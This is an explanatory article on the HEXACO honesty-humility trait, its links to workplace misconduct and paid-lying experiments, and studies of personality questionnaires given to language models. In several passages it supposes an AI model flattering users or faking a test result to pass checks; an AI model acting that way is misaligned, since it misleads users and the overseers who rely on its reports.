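# Honesty-humility and other human personality traits applied to AI assistants

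## What honesty-humility measures, and what its transfer to a language model would require

Honesty-humility is a personality trait, a lasting tendency to be sincere, fair, modest and uninterested in wealth and status. It is one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, which the psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton developed from the late 1990s on. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, they write that people with very high scores avoid manipulating others for personal gain and feel little temptation to break rules. People with very low scores flatter others to get what they want, break rules for profit and have a strong sense of their own importance. Workers with low scores also report more workplace deviance, which Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, define as voluntary behaviour that violates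 important norms of an organisation and so harms it or its members. Examples include stealing from the employer and insulting a colleague.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now answer customers, write code and handle files, and people who give them this work would like to know beforehand whether they will cut corners. A questionnaire would be an easy way to find out, so researchers have given personality questionnaires to language models, the text-predicting programs on which assistants run. This assumes that a trait found in people also describes a program. We can state that assumption, here called transfer, only as clearly as we can define the trait in people.

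### From adjectives to six traits

People coin words for the differences they care about in each other, so a dictionary is a sensible place to look for personality traits. Researchers ask a few hundred people to rate themselves or an acquaintance on a list of adjectives that describe character, then see which ratings are correlated. People who rate themselves high on "sly" will often rate themselves high on "cunning" too, and lower on "truthful".

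Factor analysis is the statistical method that finds these groupings. It treats each rating as a weighted sum of a few unobserved dimensions, plus noise:

rating = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + noise

Each F is a person's standing on one dimension, or factor. Each λ, or loading, is how strongly the adjective reflects that factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two adjectives in the model is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. Two adjectives that load .6 and .5 on one factor and zero on the rest should therefore correlate at .30. The software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the full table of correlations. The researcher decides how many factors to keep and what to call them.

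Through the 1990s most psychologists described personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These came mainly from English word lists. Dutch, Hungarian and Italian studies each found another dimension, which set sincerity and integrity against greed, boastfulness and hypocrisy. According to the editorial *New Developments in HEXACO Personality Research*, nobody noticed that these findings matched until a 1999 Korean study produced the same dimension. Scientific American's *How to Pick a Great Worker* recounts that Lee and Ashton began that study as graduate students, using about 400 common Korean adjectives. Besides variants of the Big Five, they found a sixth group of adjectives, with "truthful" and "frank" at one end and "sly" and "cunning" at the other.

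Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, then re-examined word studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and found much the same six factors in all of them. The Big Five appeared less consistently across languages. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) found that it appeared readily in only seven of 15. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the studies that had confirmed five factors yield the six-factor version when the analyst extracts one more, as Saucier (2009) pointed out in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*.

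The most likely reason early English studies missed the sixth factor, which the editorial credits to Saucier, is that the compilers of their word lists left out many words about morality. No statistical method can recover a dimension whose words are missing from the list. In *A Hierarchical Analysis of 1,710 English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, Ashton worked with a far longer list and 310 people, and the editorial counts the result among the English studies that support a sixth factor.

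HEXACO stands for honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Its main addition to the Big Five is honesty-humility. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness closely match their Big Five counterparts. Emotionality and agreeableness cover somewhat different ground from neuroticism and Big Five agreeableness. For instance, a hot temper now counts as low agreeableness.

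Not everyone accepts that personality has six factors. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, analysed 11 word studies jointly and found three core components. Bizumic and Monaghan (2020), in *The HEXACO Model*, accept most of the case for HEXACO but doubt that its factor structure is universal. *Two, Five, Six, Eight (Thousand)* (2020), a reply to Ashton and Lee, argues that the dispute over the number is no longer useful and that researchers should pick whichever model represents the traits they care about. On that advice, HEXACO is a good choice for studying misconduct, whatever the true number of factors, because the Big Five has no separate scale for honesty-humility.

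### The four facets

After identifying the factor, Lee and Ashton wrote statements to measure it. By 2002 they were using 18 statements per trait, and they later divided each trait into four narrower ones, called facets. Their current questionnaire comes in versions of 200, 100 and 60 statements. The table paraphrases one statement per facet from the shortest version, which *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) prints in full.

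| Facet | What it covers | A statement, paraphrased | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Being genuine with people instead of charming favours out of them | I would not butter up my boss for a pay rise, even if it would work | raises the score |
| Fairness | Avoiding fraud and corruption | Fake banknotes would tempt me if I were certain of getting away with it | lowers the score |
| Greed avoidance | Indifference to wealth, luxury and signs of status | Owning costly things would give me great pleasure | lowers the score |
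| Modesty | Making no claim to special treatment | I deserve more respect than most people do | lowers the score |

The 60-item version of the questionnaire has ten statements for honesty-humility. People answer each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Where agreement indicates low honesty-humility, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. The scorer then averages the ten results.

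None of the ten is about whether a person gets facts right or admits to not knowing something, which is often what AI researchers mean by "honesty". *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested the honesty of language models by comparing their stated confidence with the accuracy of their answers. An assistant could do perfectly on that test and still praise a hopeless business plan because its author seems proud of it. Such praise is much closer to what the sincerity facet covers.

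The statements also assume a human life. An assistant has no salary or car, yet *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on controlling language models' behaviour, takes its statements from the 100-item version, including one about wanting to be seen in a very expensive car. Sincerity and fairness have plausible counterparts in an assistant's work, since an assistant can flatter a user or fake a test result. Greed avoidance and modesty have fewer, and a model's high score on them may mean only that the statements don't apply to it.

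### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements give the same score. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, shows whether the statements in a scale hang together. For k statements with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Among Ashton and Lee's 936 students, the ten honesty-humility statements had an average correlation of .27, for which the formula gives an alpha of .79, the value they report. In a second sample, of 734 adults in Oregon, alpha was .74. Under the formula, alpha also rises with the number of statements, so a hundred statements with an average correlation of only .10 would still reach .92. Length is the main reason the full questionnaire's scales have alphas around .90, while the facets of the 100-item version, with four statements each, average only about .7 in the figures that Heckman (2022) presents.

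Alpha can be calculated from a single sitting, whereas a retest measures whether the same person gives similar answers some weeks later. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a retest is to run the questionnaire again in a fresh conversation.

Validity is how well a score measures what its makers claim it measures. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it is worthless as a measure of honesty. Honesty-humility does reasonably well on the several checks psychologists use for validity. Scores should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity). When close acquaintances filled in the questionnaire about 462 of the students, their ratings correlated .54 with the students' own. Scores should also differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity). Honesty-humility correlated .41 with Big Five agreeableness among the students and .34 among the Oregon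 adults, and no higher than .24 with any other Big Five trait.

The statements also grouped as the theory predicts, with each one loading highest on the factor of its own scale. Ashton and Lee had picked the 60 statements for clean loadings among students, so the Oregon adults provide the better evidence here. Even in that sample, the six factors accounted for only 29% of the variance in the answers, so most of the variation in people's answers to a given statement lies outside the six traits.

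The last check, and the most important for anyone choosing an employee or an assistant, is whether scores predict relevant behaviour. In people, honesty-humility scores do predict such behaviour, including workplace deviance.

### A score is a place in a population

A raw score carries little information by itself. *Your HEXACO-PI-R Results*, a sample of the feedback given to people who take the questionnaire, lists an honesty-humility score of 3.69 beside the median of 3.22 and the range that holds the middle 80% of people, 2.41 to 3.97. This person is therefore above the median but within the middle 80%. The same person's score of 3.00 on modesty is well below the median of 3.63, whereas a 3.00 on greed avoidance would have been above the median of 2.63.

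Whether a score counts as high also depends on the comparison group. In Ashton and Lee's data, students averaged 3.30 (women) and 3.04 (men) on honesty-humility, while Oregon adults averaged 3.98 and 3.76. A score of 3.69 would be above average among the students and slightly below average among the Oregon adults. According to Scientific American, honesty-humility tends to rise between the ages of about 20 and 60, while people mostly keep their rank among their peers. Keeping that rank is a large part of what psychologists mean when they call a trait stable.

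In this tradition, a trait is a difference between individuals, so it can't be measured where nobody differs. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) encountered this problem in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, which repeated the study of 1,710 English adjectives with invented characters played by GPT-4 in place of human volunteers. One set of characters consisted mostly of professionals. For 44 of the adjectives, including "dishonest", "deceitful" and "fraudulent", every character in that set gave the same answer, so those adjectives couldn't correlate with any others. No honesty-humility factor emerged from the set, and Mercer and colleagues attribute this to biographies with only mild faults, such as poor time management.

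It is also unclear what counts as an individual. Mercer and colleagues compared characters played by one model, while others compare different models, or one model under different settings. These are separate populations, so a pattern across 25 companies' products need not hold between two runs of one product. A uniform answer also does not prove that a disposition is absent. If every assistant on the market refused bribes, they might all share the disposition, but honesty-humility scores would be useless for choosing between them.

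### How an AI assistant is made

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, a computer processes a vast amount of text from books, web pages and other sources. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. To produce text, the program picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the existing text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get different answers.

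The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. It will continue a swindler's confession or a priest's sermon in the voice of its author, because its training text contained both kinds of writing.

Post-training pushes a language model's output towards one character, typically polite, helpful and cautious. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative responses, and developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Han and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that most questionnaire scores varied less from run to run after post-training.

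The weights are then fixed, but the model receives more text before it answers. This text usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the company that deploys the assistant. The conversation with the user follows.

A persona, the character that the output expresses, can enter at each of these points. Pretraining gives the model a range of possible characters, and post-training makes one of them the default. A system prompt can replace the default for the length of a conversation. Mercer and colleagues did this with short biographies that gave a name, an age, an occupation, hobbies and a few personality facts. The conversation can shift the character again. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that asking a model to evaluate a policy tended to move its later answers or behaviour towards that policy, even though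 nobody had asked it to comply. A questionnaire score therefore describes a model together with everything in its context at the time. People's answers also depend on their moods and circumstances, but researchers can replace a model's biography with a paragraph of text, which they can't do with a person's.

### Four questions about transfer

The claim that honesty-humility transfers to language models combines at least four separate claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

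1. Are a model's scores repeatable?
2. Do the questionnaire items group as they do in people?
3. Do the scores predict behaviour outside the questionnaire?
4. Does changing the trait change that behaviour?

A model's score should be repeatable, or reliable, meaning that it stays about the same when the test is run again, when the answer options are reordered, and when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning. Otherwise, there is no consistent result to explain.

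Whether the four facets occur together matters because the total score is their average. The average makes sense for people, because those who would refuse a bribe also tend not to flatter. A model might refuse the bribe and still flatter, since post-training could teach it to refuse anything that looks like a crime and also teach it to flatter by rewarding answers that users like. A middling honesty-humility score would then not accurately describe either how it responds to bribes or how much it flatters.

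*Measure what Matters* (2025) states the standard requirement for prediction, that a validly measured HEXACO score should be reflected consistently in behavioural choices. Kocielnik and colleagues note that in people the correlation between a broad trait and one specific behaviour rarely exceeds about .20. Detecting a correlation that weak with reasonable confidence takes roughly 200 individuals, far more than the number of models in most studies. If a score fails to predict a single behaviour across a dozen models, that is therefore weak evidence against transfer. Behaviour summed over many occasions is a fairer test for both models and people.

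The question about change is whether changing the trait changes behaviour. Scores and behaviour can be correlated because something else, such as the developer's training data, shaped both. Psychologists can seldom test this by raising a person's honesty-humility, but they can do so with a model, through a persona prompt, further training or direct changes to its internal workings, and then check whether its behaviour changes along with its score. If only the questionnaire answers change, the experimenters have changed only the model's self-description.

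*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a clear example of questionnaire scores that are repeatable but predict behaviour poorly. Contreras suspected that earlier attempts to predict behaviour might have failed because they used questionnaires designed for humans, so he wrote 300 new items about assistant behaviours, such as refusing requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, none of them honesty-humility, with alphas of at least .930, and the consistency of the models' scores across repeated runs was at least .965. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings averaged .09 across the five factors.

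Based on its questionnaire answers, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was 0.32 standard deviations less guarded than the average of the 25 models, but human raters placed it 1.92 standard deviations above the average for guardedness.

The scores were stable only within one format. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models ranked in an unrelated order. The failure on prediction is harder to dismiss. The ratings covered many responses per model, so the correlation of .54 between students and their acquaintances is a fairer comparison than the .20 for single acts. Those acquaintances had typically known the students for three years, while Contreras's raters saw only samples of text, but he calculated that noise in the ratings would still have allowed correlations of .55 to .78.

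## Honesty-humility and misconduct among human workers

Questionnaire answers predict behaviour better in people than they did in Contreras's 25 language models. People low in honesty-humility report more misconduct at work, and they lie more often when researchers give them a chance to make money by lying. This evidence is the main reason to try the questionnaire on an AI assistant.

### Measuring workplace deviance

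The management researchers Sandra Robinson and Rebecca Bennett developed the standard definition of workplace deviance as voluntary and harmful norm-breaking, which excludes honest mistakes and harmless rule-breaking. Researchers usually separate organisational deviance, such as theft or lateness, from interpersonal deviance, such as rudeness to a colleague.

Workers tend to hide their misconduct, so researchers mostly ask them about it in anonymous questionnaires. Bennett and Robinson published the most common one in 2000. Another, the CWB-Checklist (for "counterproductive work behaviour", the other name for deviance), lists 32 acts, including being rude to customers, taking tools home without permission and leaving early. Workers report how many times they did each act in the past week, from 0 to 4 or more, and the researcher adds up the answers, counting "4 or more" as 4. Someone who was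 rude to customers twice and left early once scores 3. The score doesn't reflect how serious each act was, so taking home a stapler counts as much as taking home a laptop.

### The size of the link

In 2020, Pletzer and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 29 studies of workplace deviance and the HEXACO traits, pooling the results and giving larger studies more weight. All the deviance figures they used were self-reported. The table gives their results for honesty-humility, its four facets and the two other traits with the strongest links to deviance. The intervals are for the corrected correlations.

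| Trait or facet | Studies | People | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 27 | 8,875 | −.35 | −.42 | −.48 to −.36 |
| Fairness | 16 | 5,055 | −.42 | −.52 | −.56 to −.48 |
| Sincerity | 16 | 5,055 | −.28 | −.36 | −.41 to −.31 |
| Modesty | 16 | 5,055 | −.23 | −.30 | −.34 to −.25 |
| Greed avoidance | 16 | 5,055 | −.21 | −.25 | −.28 to −.22 |
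| Conscientiousness | 18 | 5,714 | −.33 | −.39 | −.45 to −.33 |
| Agreeableness | 18 | 5,714 | −.17 | −.21 | −.25 to −.16 |

The correlations are negative because people with higher scores report less deviance. The corrected values estimate what the correlation would be if both questionnaires were perfectly reliable:

corrected r = observed r / √(α₁ × α₂)

For instance, correcting for alphas of .80 on the personality scale and .86 on the deviance scale changes an observed correlation of −.35 to −.42. Employers only have imperfect questionnaires, so the observed correlation is the safer guide to what they can learn from an applicant's score.

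Take a correlation of −.40, which lies between the two. Squaring it gives the share of the variance that it accounts for, 16%, which leaves 84% of the variation in reported deviance unexplained. A popular way to picture such a correlation is to split people into halves on both measures. About 70% of low scorers and 30% of high scorers then fall in the more deviant half. Those percentages come from adding half the correlation to 50% and subtracting it from 50%, and they are right if −.40 is the correlation between the two splits themselves. Splitting continuous scores at the median discards information, however. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at −.40 before the split, the share of low scorers in the more deviant half is

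1/2 + arcsin(.40)/π ≈ .63

The share of high scorers is then 37%. Even this is approximate, since most workers' deviance scores are close to zero. If an employer used the questionnaire as a filter, about 37 of every 100 low scorers it turned away would have been in the better-behaved half.

The correlation also varies between studies more than chance would produce. Pletzer and colleagues' estimates imply that the true correlation for honesty-humility lies between −.62 and −.22 in 80% of comparable settings. The range for Fairness is much narrower, from −.59 to −.45.

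Fairness is the facet of honesty-humility that best predicts misconduct. In nine data sets with 2,570 people, Pletzer and colleagues found that all six HEXACO traits together accounted for 24.4% of the variance in deviance. Fairness alone accounted for 18.7%, about three-quarters as much, although it is measured with only four or eight statements, depending on the version, against 96 or 192 for the six traits. Fairness and diligence, a facet of conscientiousness, together accounted for 24.3%. When they entered all 24 facets at once, sincerity and modesty made only small contributions of their own and greed avoidance made none, so the total honesty-humility score dilutes fairness with three weaker predictors.

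In the analysis with six traits, conscientiousness and honesty-humility each contributed about two-fifths of the explained variance in deviance. Conscientiousness perhaps mattered as much as honesty-humility because deviance covers lateness as well as theft.

The Big Five predict workplace deviance less well than the HEXACO traits do. According to the earlier *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019), the HEXACO traits explain 31.97% of the variance in deviance and the Big Five explain 19.05%. The comparison in the 2020 paper, which doesn't correct for unreliability, shows a similar gap, with 24.4% for HEXACO and 13.3% for the Big Five.

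In *The Importance of Being Humble*, Lee, Berry and Gonzalez-Mulé (2019) found nearly the same relationship between honesty-humility and deviance, a corrected correlation of −.44. (This is Youngduk Lee, not the Kibeom Lee who co-developed HEXACO.) Honesty-humility correlated only .13 with voluntary helpfulness, such as covering a colleague's shift, and .15 with how well people did their core tasks, so a high score is weak evidence that someone will be good at the job. Adding honesty-humility to the Big Five, general mental ability and integrity tests, which are questionnaires that employers use to screen out dishonest applicants, improved predictions of misconduct but not of helpfulness or task performance.

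### Co-workers, job applicants and private dice rolls

Some researchers have surveyed workers repeatedly and also asked their co-workers about them. In *Moral Character in the Workplace*, Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2014) studied two samples totaling 1,514 full-time employees in the United States. The employees filled in the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and other character scales, then the 32-act checklist every week for 12 weeks. The researchers also asked them for a co-worker's e-mail address, and 341 co-workers described what the employee had done over the past month.

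Cohen and colleagues sorted the employees into groups with low, average and high "moral character", based on their scores on about 20 traits. The low and high groups differed by roughly 1.5 standard deviations or more on honesty-humility, but also on conscientiousness, empathic concern and guilt proneness. Over the three months, employees in the low group reported more misconduct than those in the average group, even when the researchers controlled for age, sex, income and whether the employer enforced an ethics code.

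Co-workers also reported more misconduct by the low group, clearly in the second sample and less certainly in the first (p = .07). They noticed no difference between the average and high groups, probably because they saw little misconduct by either. They also missed a great deal, since employees in the low group admitted to more acts in the first week than their co-workers observed in a month.

These groups mix honesty-humility with many other traits. In Scientific American, Cohen writes that honesty-humility, conscientiousness and guilt proneness each predicted deviance. Cohen also writes that the agreement between co-workers and employees rules out the possibility that some people are just more willing to confess. The agreement makes that possibility much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the employees chose which co-worker to name and fewer than a quarter of them have a co-worker's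 report.

Job applicants have an obvious reason to claim that they would never steal. In *HEXACO personality predicts counterproductive work behavior and organizational citizenship behavior*, Anglim, Lievens and colleagues (2018) compared 260 people who completed the 200-item questionnaire as part of a real job application with 347 who completed it for confidential research. About 18 months later, both groups answered a confidential survey about their conduct at work. Honesty-humility predicted less misconduct in both groups, and personality scores overall were only slightly less predictive for the applicants, so faking at the hiring stage didn't make the questionnaire useless. However, misconduct was also self-reported, so the study couldn't detect people who lied both times.

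The best evidence that doesn't depend on confessions comes from experiments in which participants can lie for money. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 of these, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private and receives €5 for reporting a particular outcome. The experimenters can't tell who lied, but they know how often the outcome occurs by chance. If p is that probability and d is the proportion of people prepared to lie, then the proportion who claim the prize is

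P(claim) = d + (1 − d)p

In one of the experiments, participants had a 25% chance of winning, and 44% claimed they had won. Solving for d, the proportion prepared to lie, gives (.44 − .25)/.75, or about .25.

Across all 16 experiments, an estimated 26% of participants lied. The estimate was 38% for people one standard deviation below the mean on honesty-humility and 15% for people one standard deviation above it. Heck and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.60), meaning that the odds of lying roughly halve with each additional standard deviation of honesty-humility.

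None of the other five HEXACO traits had a noteworthy relation with cheating, including conscientiousness, which had predicted workplace deviance as well as honesty-humility did. Conscientious people may be more punctual and careful at work but not much less willing to lie for profit.

Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, confirmed the link between low honesty-humility and dishonesty with 1,916 people and two paid tests of dishonesty. They also tried six measures of agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to honesty-humility. According to the summary in University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), several of these measures predicted dishonesty, but none improved the prediction once honesty-humility was included, while adding honesty-humility improved the prediction from each of them.

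These experiments are a useful check on the workplace surveys because participants were paid for what they claimed and were not asked to rate their own honesty about it. However, a single lie for €5 is much less serious than embezzlement, and the person harmed is a researcher who has budgeted for the loss.

### Overlap, self-report and circumstances

Some of the link between honesty-humility and deviance may come from the wording of the questionnaires. On the Fairness facet, respondents rate whether they would take a large bribe, or steal a million dollars if they could never be caught. On a deviance questionnaire, they report whether they have taken things from their employer, so to some extent they are answering the same question twice. This overlap doesn't matter to an employer who only wants a prediction, but it makes explaining theft by low honesty-humility nearly circular, like saying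 that a worker steals because he is the sort of person who would steal.

Overlap between the Fairness statements and the misconduct measures probably inflates the figure for Fairness in the workplace surveys, but it can't account for the whole link between honesty-humility and misconduct. Statements about modesty and greed avoidance mention no offence, yet scores on them correlate with deviance at −.30 and −.25. In the experiments, modesty predicted cheating about as well as Fairness, with odds ratios of 0.64 and 0.63, and all four facets still contributed when Heck and colleagues analysed them together. They advise caution about the facet results because the short questionnaire has only two or three statements per facet.

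Self-reports can also strengthen the correlation, because someone who wants to look good will deny both greed and theft, while a frank person may admit to both. Consistent with this, Pletzer and colleagues found a weaker link for honesty-humility when researchers measured the trait and the deviance at different times. But in half of the cheating experiments, at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the chance to cheat, and the link was no weaker in those.

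Age could also create a correlation between honesty-humility and misconduct without one causing the other, since honesty-humility rises over adult life and older employees misbehave a little less. Pletzer, Oostrom and Voelpel found a correlation of −.124 between age and deviance across 198 samples in *Age and workplace deviance*. But when Heck and colleagues controlled for age and sex, the odds ratio for honesty-humility only moved from 0.53 to 0.56.

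Circumstances matter as well. Abusive supervision explains 13.7% of the variance in deviance, and unfair procedures explain 7.3%. Pletzer and colleagues point out that the HEXACO traits explain more than either, but this compares six traits together with one circumstance at a time. Honesty-humility alone, with an observed correlation of −.35, explains about 12%, which is close to the figure for abusive supervision.

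The link between honesty-humility and misconduct can also depend on circumstances. In *Honesty-Humility and Perceptions of Organizational Politics in Predicting Workplace Outcomes*, Wiltshire, Bourdage and Lee (2014) surveyed 268 employees about how political their workplace was, meaning how much people schemed for their own advantage. Employees low in honesty-humility were more likely to misbehave when they saw their workplace as political, and this effect was weaker among those high in the trait.

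Even the cheating experiments, which have similar designs, differ widely in how many people lied. Using the formula above, the estimated proportion prepared to lie was under 2% in one experiment and about 48% in another, even though the prize in the second was only 25 US cents. A person's honesty-humility score may indicate who is more likely to cheat in a given setting, but it does not reliably predict how much cheating there will be.

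### Why low scorers might misbehave more

Heck and colleagues draw on Lee and Ashton's explanation that people low in honesty-humility are willing to exploit others. Working life offers many small chances to gain at someone else's expense, such as padding an expense claim or taking credit for a colleague's idea. People low in the trait take more of these chances than people high in it, who pass up most of them. This would account for the weak relation with task performance, because doing a job well doesn't usually involve exploiting anyone. It accounts less naturally for interpersonal deviance, because insulting a colleague rarely brings any gain, yet Pletzer and colleagues found that interpersonal deviance was about as closely related to honesty-humility as organisational deviance was.

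The explanation depends on the person having something to gain. Participants in the cheating experiments kept the money, and a worker who takes tools home can use them. In earlier work cited by Heck and colleagues, much larger prizes hardly changed the proportion of people who lied, so the size of the gain seems to matter less than one might expect. An AI assistant that fakes a test result keeps nothing, and any money goes to the user or the company. However, its training may have rewarded it for passing tests, which is a possible counterpart to personal gain.

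Some people stay honest because they don't much want the money they could get by cheating, and others because they want it but restrain themselves. Lee and Ashton attribute this restraint to conscientiousness, and expected people low in both conscientiousness and honesty-humility to be especially inclined towards crime. Heck and colleagues looked for this combined effect in the cheating data and found evidence against it. People low in honesty-humility cheated more whether or not they were conscientious. A person who agrees that fake banknotes would tempt them is reporting a feeling they can recognise. A language model can give the same answer, but it's unclear whether anything inside it corresponds to wanting the money.

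Outside the laboratory, wrongdoers usually risk being caught, and fear of that might deter people who would otherwise cheat. Lee and Ashton expected fearful people low in honesty-humility to exploit others only in sneaky ways that avoid confrontation. Heck and colleagues therefore tested whether emotionality, the HEXACO trait that includes fearfulness, weakened the link between low honesty-humility and cheating. The results were 23 times more probable if emotionality had no such effect than if it did. They had also expected the link to be stronger when the winning outcome was common, since a false claim looks less suspicious then, but the evidence was against this too. No individual liar could be identified in these experiments, so the risk of detection may still matter at work. A worker who is caught may lose a job and a reputation, which an AI assistant doesn't have in the same sense, although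 its developer can retrain it.

Finally, the explanation requires a person who persists over time. Among 845 of the employees whom Cohen and colleagues followed, honesty-humility scores from the first and last surveys, 13 weeks apart, correlated at .66. In Anglim and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores predicted conduct a year and a half later. The applicant who fills in the form is the same person who later handles the cash, benefits from any theft and worries about being caught. When an AI assistant answers a questionnaire in one conversation and processes invoices in another, the two conversations may share weights but no memory, and the persona may differ too.

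## Personality questionnaires answered by language models

For *Who is GPT-3?* (2022), Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire. Later researchers interpret the result differently. Mercer and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored much like human samples when the prompt included its previous answers, while *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes the answers as inconsistent and the study as a reason to doubt such surveys. Studies of newer models disagree in much the same way. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers change between runs of a questionnaire and what they count as a respondent.

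### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The researcher writes a prompt with an instruction, a statement and the answer options. For example, the researcher might ask the model to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately "I value cooperation over competition" describes it. Researchers commonly get the answer either by using a program to extract the number from the model's written reply or by taking whichever of the five numbers the model assigns the highest probability. The second method always produces a score, even if the model would have replied that the question doesn't apply to it.

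The researcher also has to decide whether to present all the statements in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones, or each in a fresh one. The prompt may keep the assistant's default character or give it a biography to play. The use of biographies matters a good deal when interpreting the most favourable results.

### The case for reliable scores

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, so their results don't cover honesty-humility. They also gave each model 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression and creativity.

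Calculating reliability requires many respondents, and each model is only one. The researchers therefore simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options. One biography described someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter.

The larger post-trained models gave very consistent answers to the statements within each scale. The post-trained Flan-PaLM 62B had reliability figures in the mid to high .90s on average. PaLM 62B, the base model of the same size, had Cronbach's alphas between −.55 and .67.

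The table shows two of the validity checks for some of the models. The convergent figure is the average correlation between matching scales on the two questionnaires, such as the two extraversion scales. The discriminant figure is how much higher that correlation is than the correlations between scales that don't match. The researchers wanted a difference of at least .40.

| Model | Post-trained? | Convergent correlation | Discriminant difference |
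|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | yes | .90 | .48 |

Only five of the 18 models reached .40 on the second check, and no base model came close on either check. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, therefore claims reliable and valid measurement only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

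Another check was whether scores relate to other characteristics as they do in people. Agreeable people are less aggressive, and in the larger post-trained models, agreeableness scores fell as aggression scores rose. But the aggression scores also came from a questionnaire, so the correlation shows only that a model's self-descriptions agree with each other. Serapio-García warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

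The 1,250 respondents were also all the same model. The high alphas show that when a prompt makes a model describe itself as outgoing on one statement, it does so on the other statements about being outgoing. To do this, a model has to recognise which descriptions of people go together, which it could learn from text about people. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the consistency comes from the abilities behind following instructions and understanding language. Their result is good evidence that capable models can play a character consistently across a long questionnaire. It is much weaker evidence about whether the assistant has a character of its own when the prompt contains no biography.

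### A dishonesty factor among 310 characters

Mercer and colleagues repeated the 1,710-adjective study with GPT-4, which is the closest test of whether honesty-humility itself appears in a model's answers. They asked GPT-4 to write 310 biographies, with occupations matched to the 2021 census of England and Wales, and then to play each character. In each role, GPT-4 rated the character on every adjective, using a nine-point scale from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate", and explained each rating.

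When the researchers extracted six factors, the first was dishonesty, with an alpha of .94. Two others were introversion (.97) and disagreeableness (.91). These three are recognisable as honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, mostly from their negative ends. The remaining factors, which the researchers named unconventionality, dominance and provincial, had alphas of −.20, −.47 and −.42. None of the six adequately matched emotionality or conscientiousness.

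A negative alpha means that the words in a factor correlate negatively on average. This can happen when the words have little in common, or when a factor contains opposites and the scores at one end haven't been reversed. In Mercer and colleagues' five-factor version, the assertiveness factor contained both "placid" and "forceful", and its alpha was −.56. Some of the poor alphas may therefore be due more to how the words were scored than to the structure of the factors. The dishonesty factor was less prone to this problem because nearly all its leading words pointed in the same direction.

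The best solution by average alpha had ten factors. Dishonesty was still the first factor, and "sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive" all loaded on it at .93 or higher. Emotionality split into three factors, one of which was mainly about gender, with "womanly" and "gentlemanlike" at opposite ends. GPT-4's characters therefore had something like honesty-humility, but not the six-trait structure it belongs to in humans.

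Characters who scored high on the dishonesty factor scored low on honesty-humility in the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire, with a correlation of −.81. Mercer and colleagues then had other models answer the questionnaire as the same characters. GPT-4's adjective ratings correlated with the new honesty-humility scores at −.77 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −.85 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but only −.21 for the much smaller Llama 3.2.

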